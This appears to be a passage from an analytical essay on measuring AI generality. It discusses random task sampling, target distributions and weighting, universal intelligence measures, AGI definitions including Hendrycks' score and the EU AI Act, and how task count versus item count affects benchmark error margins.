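The reasoning so far holds however the evaluator chose the eight tasks. Now suppose she drew them at random from the ten, so that she was equally likely to leave out any of the 45 possible pairs. If the system would fail exactly two of the ten tasks, it could pass all eight tested tasks only if she left out those two, and the chance of that was 1 in 45. If it would fail only one, the chance of eight passes was 1 in 5, because nine of the 45 pairs include that task.

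These figures hold for any fixed pattern of results because every pair of tasks had the same chance of being left out. It doesn't matter which tasks the system would fail, why it would fail them, or whether the tasks resemble one another. Even an opponent who knew the system's weaknesses could not change the figures by choosing the ten tasks, provided he chose them before the draw. But the result on each task must not depend on the draw. A developer who learned which eight tasks were drawn and trained the system on them would break this condition.

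The evaluator could therefore make it a rule to conclude, after a clean draw, that the system would fail at most one of the ten tasks. If the system would fail three or more, a clean draw is impossible. If it would fail exactly two, one draw in 45 is clean and leads her to a false conclusion. So whichever tasks the system would fail, the rule produces a false conclusion in at most about 2% of draws.

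Both this answer and the earlier answer of 50% are correct, although they seem to conflict. We can imagine 1,024 systems, one for each pattern, with a separate random draw of eight tasks for each.

| Tasks the system would fail | Number of systems | Chance of a clean draw | Clean draws expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 10 | 1/5 | 2 |
| Two | 45 | 1/45 | 1 |
| Three or more | 968 | 0 | 0 |

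On average, four of the 1,024 systems pass all eight of their tested tasks. One of the four passes both of its untested tasks, two pass one each, and one passes neither, so together they pass half of their untested tasks. The rule gives a false conclusion for only one system in 1,024, but it gives a conclusion for only four, so it is wrong for a quarter of the systems it applies to. There are 45 patterns with two failures and only one with none, but a random draw of eight tasks misses both failures just one time in 45, so the two cases are equally common among systems that pass all eight.

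The 1 in 45 calculation takes the pattern as known and averages over the draws the evaluator might have made, whereas the 50% calculation takes her actual results as known and averages over the patterns that could have produced them. Wolpert objected to the guarantee for cross-validation because it uses the first kind of calculation. The philosopher Ian Hacking, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a method that is usually right from a conclusion that is credible on each occasion.

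To get from 1 in 45 to a probability about this system, she needs a starting probability for each number of failures. A uniform prior on the success rate makes every number of failures from zero to ten equally likely. Multiplying these equal probabilities by the chances of a clean draw gives relative weights of 1, 1/5 and 1/45 for zero, one and two failures. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights become probabilities of 82%, 16% and 2%. The expected score on the two untested tasks is then 90%, the same as Laplace's rule gives.

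If the evaluator chooses the tasks at random, she no longer has to assume that they are exchangeable, because every task has the same chance of being tested. If the system would fail both untested tasks, the draw had only a 1-in-45 chance of leaving out exactly those two. The result is therefore good evidence against two failures, unless she had strong reasons to expect them before the test.

### Tasks outside the pool

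The guarantee covers only the ten tasks from which she drew. An eleventh task had no chance of being among the eight, so the figure of 1 in 45 doesn't apply to it. If the pool contains ten kinds of office work, the random draw supports a conclusion about those ten. Claiming that the system can do office work in general also requires a reason to think that the ten are typical.

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend an argument by Donald Williams and David Stove that most large samples from any finite population have roughly the same make-up as the population. Someone with a large sample and no reason to think it unusual should therefore believe that it probably matches. Marcus Giaquinto objected that a sample of ravens can mislead if most of the non-black ones live in remote regions where few people see them. Campbell and Franklin answer that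 this is a mere possibility, and that demanding proof that a sample is representative amounts to demanding to know the population's make-up in advance.

The table of 1,024 systems shows a gap in the argument, which Hacking and the philosopher Patrick Maher identified in general terms. Most samples may match their populations even when most samples with a particular result do not. A clean draw matches its pool perfectly only when the system passes all ten tasks. If all patterns are equally likely, this happens in one clean draw in four.

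A reader of benchmark results can leave much of that dispute aside, because Campbell and Franklin also withdraw their support when there is reason for suspicion. In their example, a sealed room holds a million black and white balls. Someone inside passes out one ball at a time through a slot and takes it back after the observer has looked at it. After 3,000 turns, 95% of the balls shown have been black. Campbell and Franklin agree that the observer should hesitate to conclude that 95% of the balls in the room are black, since the person inside may have a reason for handing out particular balls. A developer that chooses which test results to publish is in a similar position to that person, as is a benchmark builder who selects tasks after seeing how models perform on them. Even on the more permissive view, the selection in those cases has to be checked before anyone generalises from the score.

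### The assumptions to check

The number of tasks can also be misleading. If the eight tested tasks were really versions of one task, they would provide little more evidence than a single pass, and after one pass out of one, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 probability of passing the next task. The table lists what a reader has to check before using tested tasks to predict untested ones.

| Assumption | What it requires | Sign that it has failed |
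|---|---|---|
| The target distribution is stated | The claim specifies which tasks it covers and how much weight each one has. | Two people who accept the claim disagree about whether failure on a particular task would count against it. |
| Its tasks share structure | Success on some tasks in the target makes success on the others more likely. | Among comparable systems, those that pass the tested tasks do no better on the other tasks than those that fail them. |
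| The tested tasks represent it | A random draw from the target, or a specific argument, connects the tested tasks to the rest. | Someone picked or removed tasks after seeing results, or the test leaves out a whole kind of work that the claim covers. |
| There are enough independent tasks | The tested tasks provide many separate pieces of evidence. | The score changes sharply when someone merges similar tasks or removes a few of them. |
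| The system was not specially prepared for them | The developer did nothing to improve results on the tested tasks that would not equally help with the rest of the target. | The score falls on new tasks of the same kind and difficulty that the developer could not have seen. |

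## Stating which tasks the claim of generality covers

A claim of general capability is about a list of tasks and a weight for each, together called the target distribution. People who make such claims seldom specify this distribution. Changing the tasks or their weights can change a system's overall score by dozens of points, even when its result on each task stays the same.

### The same results under different weights

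Suppose a benchmark gives 60% of its weight to knowledge questions, 30% to mathematics and 10% to long projects. A consultancy is thinking of buying a system scored on it, mainly for long projects.

| Kind of task | System's score | Weight in the benchmark | Weight in the consultancy's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 0.9 | 60% | 20% |
| Mathematics | 0.8 | 30% | 20% |
| Long projects | 0.3 | 10% | 60% |
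| **Average score** | | **0.81** | **0.52** |

To get from the benchmark's distribution to the consultancy's, half of the weight must move to long projects, 40 percentage points from knowledge questions and 10 from mathematics. The score is 0.9 on knowledge questions, 0.8 on mathematics and 0.3 on long projects, so the average falls by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.29.

Mathematicians call the share of weight that has to move the total variation distance. For a finite list of tasks, it is half the sum of the differences in weight, here ½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the worst that can happen is that the moving weight goes from tasks with a score of 1 to tasks with a score of 0. So for any two distributions,

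difference between the average scores ≤ total variation distance.

If the highest and lowest scores are known, multiplying the distance by the gap between those scores gives a tighter limit. Here the limit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, just above the actual difference.

If a buyer knows only the average of 0.81 and the distance of 0.5, her own average could be anywhere from 0.31 to 1. With the three separate scores, she can calculate that it is 0.52.

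Tasks that the benchmark leaves out are harder to account for, because they have no scores to reweight. Suppose they make up 30% of the target's weight, and the tested tasks share the other 70% in the benchmark's proportions. The target average is then 0.7 × 0.81 plus something between 0 and 0.3, or between about 0.57 and 0.87.

### Whether generality means anything without a distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the sentence "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, their weights, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time and memory. Majumdar's definition has nine conditions, including transfer between tasks and well-calibrated confidence. The condition closest to a breadth score requires the system to reach a certain performance level on tasks that hold at least 1 − δ of the total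 weight, where δ is a tolerated failure rate. With δ = 0.05, the system may fail on tasks that hold up to 5% of the weight.

The basic argument is sound because nobody can compute an average or a failure rate without weights. Majumdar's theorems add less to it than their wording suggests.

One of them proves that a system can count as AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses distributions that put all the weight on a single task (point masses), one on a task the system does well and the other on a task it does badly. Nobody who calls a system general has a single task in mind, though, and the proof doesn't show that the verdict changes between two distributions that people might seriously propose. The consultancy example is better evidence on that point.

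Another theorem is that a system's lowest possible average, over all ways of weighting a finite list of tasks, equals its score on its worst task, which is 0.3 in the consultancy example. Majumdar concludes that no claim of AGI can be independent of the distribution. But the same theorem shows how to make a claim that needs no weights. Whether a system scores "at least 0.8 on every task on this list" doesn't depend on how the tasks are weighted, although the speaker still has to supply the list.

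Majumdar writes of the fragility theorem that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its AGI status if it fails on at least one task. The proof moves a share η of the weight to such a task, so the system fails on at least η of the total. That breaks the breadth condition only if η is larger than δ, the tolerated failure rate, and the theorem itself includes this requirement. If δ is 5%, the proof has to move more than 5% of the weight.

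The total variation bound implies that moving a share d of the weight can raise the failure rate by at most d. If the system currently fails on 2% of the weight and is allowed to fail on 5%, no shift of 3% or less can break the condition. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only when the system is already at its allowed failure rate, including when that rate is zero. A related theorem on robustness has the same defect. Majumdar claims that a guarantee fails if some change to the tasks lowers the system's performance on any positive share of them, but the proof works only when the tolerated failure rate is zero.

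Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs, to show that no test can inspect the code of every possible system and always answer correctly whether it is AGI. Nor can any system run such a test on itself. An evaluator can still test a system, because she usually has only one to judge and can accept some risk of error. Her more immediate problem is choosing a distribution, and people have proposed several.

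### All computable environments, weighted by simplicity

The broadest proposal covers every task that a computer could generate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and its reward is the money it wins.

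Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

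Legg and Hutter can't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data, as part of intelligence. They want agents that use Occam's razor to do well on average, even if it sometimes makes them lose. For example, suppose a man offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. The player has learned that saying "yes" wins the money and "no" loses it, but on the thirteenth note the man will shoot anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

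The measure is attractive because it doesn't take human abilities as the standard and it ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight. An agent that merely records which actions have earned rewards scores higher, because doing so helps in many environments. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

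However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the measure as a definition rather than a test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable" and proposes an approximation.

A more basic objection is that few people want a system for all computable environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better on Earth than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but that wouldn't matter to its passengers. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes judging intelligence by decisions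 across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the environments' weights.

### How much a preference for simplicity helps

The no-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods perform equally well on average when every function has equal weight. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, study what happens when simpler functions have more weight. They use the universal distribution, which gives a function f the probability c × 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f and c makes the probabilities sum to 1.

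Everitt and colleagues first prove that search methods no longer tie on every measure of performance once the list of candidates is long enough. Some functions have the value 1 for one candidate and 0 for all the others. If the 1 is at the first candidate, a short program can describe the function however long the list is. With 1,048,576 candidates, there are equally many functions of this kind and too few short programs to describe them all, so at least one function needs a program of 19 bits or more. These two functions contain the same values in a different order, but the one with the shorter program is more probable. By Igel and Toussaint's condition, this difference in probability means that search methods can't tie on every measure. Everitt and colleagues also prove that search methods don't all tie on one measure practitioners care about, the number of evaluations needed to find the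 best candidate.

They then show that this advantage has a limit. For every search method, the expected number of evaluations is at least

c′ × (|X| + 1)/2,

where |X| is the number of candidates and c′ is a positive constant that stays the same for lists of any length. If the list is twice as long, the minimum is about twice as large. The reason is that a function can be simple and still be hard to search. Among a million candidates, about 20 bits are enough to state where a single 1 is, but a searcher who doesn't know the position can only try one candidate after another.

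The constant may be so small that this limit never matters in practice. Everitt and colleagues give a similar bound for computable methods and estimate that a method with a 100-bit description would have a constant of around 2^(−100). With that constant, the bound stays below one evaluation until the list has about 10^30 candidates. They describe the result as mainly of theoretical importance and note that search methods could still differ greatly.

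Someone who believes that the world is simple has a better reason to expect general success in prediction than in search. Everitt and colleagues write that methods based on the universal distribution are optimal, in a certain theoretical sense, for supervised learning and for predicting sequences. In search, each evaluation has to be used both to learn about the function and to try the candidate that looks best. When the search is for a drug, for example, the best candidate may look no different from its neighbours until someone tests it.

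### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If one machine can run another's programs using a translator c bits long, switching to the first machine adds at most c bits to any description. Legg and Hutter therefore call K nearly independent of the machine, and expect c to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

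Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. Hutter also helped create the intelligence measure they criticize. Their example is an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action matches that of AIXI with a fixed reference machine, and gives any other agent the full reward forever. A second reference machine can have such a short program for this environment that the environment receives 99% of the weight. If we calculate intelligence with the second machine, the same AIXI agent scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

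For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, one can also choose a machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

The machine affects AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. Leike and Hutter give AIXI a strong initial belief that the world will behave normally as long as AIXI follows a certain rule, but will never give it any reward again once it breaks the rule. AIXI then follows the rule unless doing so yields almost no reward, so it never finds out that the belief is false. If the rule predicts only a third of the digits correctly in a task where tossing a coin would get half, AIXI also gets only a third right.

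Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a supporter of the measure could exclude them, but would first have to define a natural machine. The definition could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but the choice of standard machine would be arbitrary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, and found that the method fails. The choice of machine matters less for predicting a computable sequence of digits, because changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. A single number for general intelligence has no such guarantee, so Legg and Hutter's formula leaves open the choice of weights it was meant to settle.

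### Difficulty of the solution

Legg and Hutter distinguish the complexity of an environment from its difficulty. An environment with intricate observations that always gives the full reward is complex but as easy as an environment can be. On their account, a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They nonetheless weight environments by complexity, because they want to reward agents for forming simple theories of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect the reward.

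José Hernández-Orallo, the computer scientist who criticized single accuracy figures, has proposed basing the measure on difficulty instead. An evaluator sorts tasks by the complexity of their simplest acceptable solution, measures success at each level of difficulty, and then combines the levels. Suppose a system solves 95% of easy tasks, 60% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. Its average is about 86% if easy tasks get 80% of the weight, medium ones 15% and hard ones 5%, but 55% if the three levels count equally.

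Sorting tasks by difficulty, measured by the length of the simplest solution, prevents many trivial tasks from producing a high score and shows where the system begins to fail. But an evaluator often doesn't know the simplest solution to a hard problem, and may not know any solution to an unsolved one. The length of a solution also depends on the language it is written in, so the measure again depends on the choice of reference machine. And a difficulty scale doesn't determine how much each level should count or which tasks to include at each level. Medical diagnosis and computer games might supply equally difficult tasks, but a hospital would want far more of the diagnosis tasks.

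### Human cognitive abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their AGI Score covers ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into which mental test scores correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

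| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now well behind the leading ones, but the table shows the effect of the weights clearly. Someone who cares only about knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning could weight each at 25% and ignore the rest. GPT-5 would then score 90% and GPT-4 would score 45%. The new weights would add 33 points to GPT-5's score, slightly more than the original 30-point gap between the two models.

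The main argument for this target is that humans are the only accepted example of general intelligence. The target is also clearly specified, and people other than AI developers did most of the work of specifying it. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately because a system can sometimes complete a broad task by compensating for a missing ability. For instance, a model that can't store new memories might keep written notes. The missing ability matters in itself to a psychologist, but an employer might not mind the notes as long as the work gets done.

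Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights to favour breadth, and the psychological theory doesn't require reaction speed to count as much as reasoning. The theory also describes how people differ from one another, and AI systems may differ in other ways. The score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. They specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and allow anyone to assess a system by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare a system for particular questions, but two careful assessors could give the same system different scores.

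### Economically valuable work

A claim of generality can cover paid work, which many investors and governments care about. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson similarly wrote in 2005 that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do.

Labour statistics can supply weights that no AI company chose, but "most" work could still mean most hours or most pay. Suppose an economy has 100 hours of work, made up of 50 hours of cleaning at $20 an hour, 30 hours of bookkeeping at $30 and 20 hours of surgery at $100. A system that outperforms people at cleaning and bookkeeping covers 80% of the hours but only 49% of the pay, so it satisfies the definition only if work is measured in hours.

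The system's success can also change weights based on pay. If the system lowers the rate for bookkeeping from $30 to $3, it still outperforms people at the same two jobs, but these now account for only 35% of the pay. Unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, has no weight. A claim could avoid some of these problems by specifying the details, for example "paid work in the United States in 2025, weighted by hours".

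In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object that an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks. This is a serious problem for anyone who insists on testing all of them, but an evaluator could instead draw a random sample from a fixed list of occupations. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also object that economically valuable work is only a subset of possible tasks and therefore isn't general. Every target a person could use is such a subset, and the objection is to the word "general" rather than to the measurement.

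### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes certain legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 3 defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however the provider puts it on the market. Developers must also be able to build the model into a variety of other products. The definition doesn't list the tasks, weight them or set a pass mark.

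Annex XIII applies at a later stage and lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model presents a systemic risk, which brings additional duties. Most of the criteria concern things like the model's size, training compute and number of users. One covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without additional training and its ability to learn new, distinct tasks.

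Counting tasks avoids the need to weight them, but it requires a rule for telling them apart. The EU's 24 official languages form 24 × 23 = 552 pairs of a source and a target language, so a program that translates between all of them performs either one task or 552, depending on the rule. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", without giving a rule for counting them. Some vagueness is useful in a law, because a company could design a model to fall just outside any fixed list. However, it makes a model's legal status poor evidence of its breadth. The definition clearly excludes a program that can only play chess, but it can't rank two language models that both satisfy it.

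### The dispute over whether general intelligence is possible

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think the search for a general target is a mistake. They see humans as specialists who don't notice their own limits. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people can't do well.

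Goldfeder and colleagues also report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", and that Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence, in this exchange, is the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. Hassabis instead credits the brain with the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither ability, because real brains have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

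Their case against general AI combines two arguments. One is that definitions of true generality conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem supports this if "every problem" means every possible function, weighted equally. But none of the targets above weights functions this way, and the theorem doesn't determine how well one system can do on any of them. A general system also doesn't have to be the best at every problem, since it could do worse than a specialist on each task and still be good enough at all of them.

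The other argument is that a system with finite energy has almost none to spend on each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, although Goldfeder and colleagues present it as a restatement. The theorem ignores computing time, and the tie it proves between search methods would hold even if they had unlimited energy. Limits on energy, memory and time have to come from physics and engineering.

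The energy argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of the energy. This is too pessimistic when one skill serves many tasks, as arithmetic serves accounting, cooking and navigation. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They cite AlphaFold, a system built to predict protein shapes, as an example of what specialisation can achieve. How much a system loses by being general is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between sets of tasks.

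An infinite number of tasks doesn't by itself make the goal impossible either. A system could devote half of its energy to one task, a quarter to the next, and so on, leaving some for every task. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments holds nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter prove, for a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by using a finite table of what AIXI would do in its first steps. Such a table would be far too large to build, which supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view that high scores on this measure are out of reach in practice. But this obstacle comes from the resources required, not from the no-free-lunch theorem.

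According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis claims that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This claim also has a weakness, because a universal Turing machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has the harder task of finding the right program from data. For any computable method of predicting 0s and 1s, a computer can run the method and output the opposite of each prediction. The method will get every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, no matter how much time, memory and data it has.

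This argument belongs to the absolute form of the no-free-lunch theorem. It refutes the literal claim that a computable learner could learn everything computable from data alone. But it barely weakens the more modest claim that a system could learn nearly everything people want from it, because the sequence is constructed only to defeat one particular method.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would qualify if it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They don't define "useful", though they mention economic value and agreement within society as possibilities. Their proposal therefore needs a target distribution too. If one system learns languages quickly and laboratory work slowly,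 and another does the reverse, which of them adapts faster overall depends on how much each kind of task counts.

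## Drawing the tasks and combining their scores

A benchmark with 20 tasks of 500 items each has 10,000 items, but for a claim about tasks outside the benchmark, it is hardly more precise than a sample of 20. This is because the 500 items in each task measure quite accurately how a system does on that task but give very little information about how its score would change on a different one.

### Error from tasks and error from items

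Suppose an evaluator has stated her target distribution. She draws n tasks from it at random, draws m items from each task, and takes the unweighted average of the scores. The system's true score on a task is the share of all possible items it would get right. Her average can differ from the average true score across the target distribution because the tasks she drew, or the items she drew within them, may be unusually easy or hard for the system.

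Let τ² be the variance of the system's true scores across the tasks in the target. An average over n independent draws then has variance τ²/n. Let σ² be the average variance of a single item's result around the true score of its task. Averaging over nm items reduces this to σ²/(nm). The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of the breadth score = τ²/n + σ²/(nm).

More items per task shrink only the second term.

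Suppose the mean score is 0.70 and the standard deviation between tasks is 0.20, so τ² = 0.04. For items marked right or wrong, σ² equals mean × (1 − mean) − τ², which is 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. With 20 tasks of 500 items each, the first term is 0.04/20 = 0.002 and the second is 0.17/10,000 = 0.000017. The square root of their sum is 0.045, so about 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 × 0.045, or about 9 percentage points, of the true average. Counting only the items would omit the first term and give a margin of about ±0.8 percentage points.

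| Tasks | Items per task | Total items | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | ±9.1 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | ±8.8 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | ±8.8 |
| 80 | 125 | 10,000 | ±4.5 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | ±2.9 |

With 10,000 items spread over 20 tasks, the evaluator could drop 90% of the items and widen the margin of error by only 0.3 points. Spreading the 10,000 items over 200 tasks instead would cut the margin of error by two thirds.

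The ±0.8 margin is correct for a narrower claim about how the system would do on new items from the same 20 tasks. In an intermediate case, where the target contains 40 tasks and she has tested 20 of them, the between-task term halves and the margin is about ±6.

The difference between two systems' scores is usually more precise than either score, because both systems take the same tasks and a hard task lowers both results. Suppose each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 between tasks, and the two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.9. The difference then varies much less from task to task than either score does, and its margin of error over 20 tasks is about ±4 points. A benchmark can therefore rank two systems correctly even when both scores are far from the target average.

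Unequal weights reduce the effective number of tasks. The between-task term becomes τ² times the sum of the squared weights. If one task has half the weight and 19 others share the rest equally, that sum is 0.263, and the benchmark is about as precise as one with 3.8 equally weighted tasks.

### Task families

The formula assumes independent draws, but benchmarks often contain several tasks of one type. Suppose the 20 tasks are five families of four, such as four programming tasks and four law exams. If the system scores above its own average on one task in a family, it will probably do so on the other three. Let the correlation between the system's scores on two tasks in the same family be r = 0.5.

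The average of k tasks from one family has variance τ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For four tasks, this is 0.04 × 2.5/4 = 0.025, whereas four independent tasks would give 0.01. Averaging over five families divides it by five, to 0.005, which is what eight independent tasks would give. In general,

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (k − 1)r),

here 20/2.5 = 8. The margin rises from about ±9 to about ±14 points.

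Adding tasks to the same five families helps very little. Even with unlimited tasks in each, the effective number can't exceed 5/0.5 = 10, and the margin stays above ±12. Twenty tasks from 20 different families would bring the margin back to ±9. An evaluator who can run only 20 tasks should therefore draw the families first and then take one task from each.

This calculation treats the five families as a random sample of the families in the target. If the target contains only these five, in equal shares, there is no uncertainty about missing families, so the margin is smaller.

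### A theorem that drops the error between tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence, and they define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. They support this with a theorem that the error of a multi-task evaluation falls in proportion to 1/√(nm), where nm is the number of tasks times the number of items per task. For 20 tasks of 500 items each, that factor is 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

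Their proof starts from the same two sources of error as the variance formula. Within each task, the gap between the measured and true error rates is of order √((C + ln(n/δ))/m). Across tasks, the gap between the average true error rate on the n drawn tasks and the target average is of order √((C + ln(1/δ))/n). C measures how varied the models under consideration are, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Equation 12 adds the two gaps, and its second term shrinks only as the number of tasks grows. But the final result, equation 14, has only one term, √((C + ln(1/δ))/(nm)). No step in the proof removes the term for the tasks, and the appendix derives the two-term version again.

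A simple case shows that the final result can't be right. Suppose a system scores 1 on half of the tasks in the target and 0 on the other half, so its target average is 0.5. An evaluator who draws one task and tests the system on unlimited items from it will measure either 0 or 1, so she will be wrong by 0.5 every time, although equation 14 implies that her error should approach zero. With 20 tasks and unlimited items, the typical error is still 0.5/√20, or about 11 points.

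For a single fixed system, 1/√(nm) correctly describes how close the measured average is to the system's true average on the n tasks in the test. Using the measured average to estimate the target average adds an error of order 1/√n. The practical advice of Dhar and colleagues still holds, because both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so testing on many tasks is better than testing on one. But their theorem is misleading for someone who has few tasks and hopes to make up for it with many items.

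### Tasks and items in agent benchmarks

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these sources of error from 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine tasks, including web browsing, scientific programming and customer service. They call the nine tasks "benchmarks" and the items "tasks", and they count different effort settings of a model as different models. Each model worked through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions.

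Their measure of reliability is the variance due to lasting differences between models, divided by that variance plus noise. A value of 1 would mean no noise. With the number of scaffolds fixed, the noise has the form

a/(scaffolds) + b/(tasks) + c/(total items),

where a comes from models that happen to suit particular scaffolds, b from models that happen to suit particular tasks, and c from individual items. If the total number of items stays the same, spreading them over more tasks reduces the middle term and leaves the others alone. Hardy and colleagues project that a fixed budget of items gives a reliability of about 0.44 when all of it goes to one task and 0.75 when it is spread over all nine.

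Adding items helped far less. Even unlimited items would raise the reliability of any one task's model ranking by at most about 0.10, because most tasks came with only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing task that already has 300 items, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Running all nine tasks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 items per task would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of about 0.71.

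Scaffolds matter because a claim about a model usually covers its use with software other than the scaffold it was tested with. Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed model-scaffold pairs, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. The first range applies to a company that will use exactly the tested combination, and the second applies to claims about the model in general.

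The projections assume that additional tasks are about as informative as the existing ones, and Hardy and colleagues warn that adding arbitrary benchmarks may not help. They also found that reliable rankings don't guarantee reliable scores, since on all nine tasks the scores were substantially less reliable than the order of the models.

### How benchmark builders choose tasks

All these margins are valid only if the tasks were drawn at random. But benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that are easy to score, reuse existing ones, and remove those that systems have solved. Each habit can push the score away from the target average.

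A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a number is correct, but it can't easily check whether a marketing plan is good. All the results that Hardy and colleagues analysed are marked as success or failure. Suppose 40% of the target's weight is on work that a program can mark, and a system scores 0.80 on that work and 0.50 on the rest. Its target average is 0.62, but a benchmark of only machine-marked tasks would give a score of 0.80. Increasing the number of such tasks from 20 to 2,000 would narrow the margin of error around 0.80 without moving the score closer to 0.62. Such benchmarks probably overstate the target average in most cases, because developers can also use automatic marking to train their systems.

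Using existing tasks saves money. The nine agent tasks all existed before the leaderboard that combined them, and the leaderboard uses only a subset of the items for four of them. But existing tasks are likely to come from a few popular families. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018, consists mainly of classifying texts and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Public tasks may also be in a system's training data, which would raise its score on them but not on the rest of the target.

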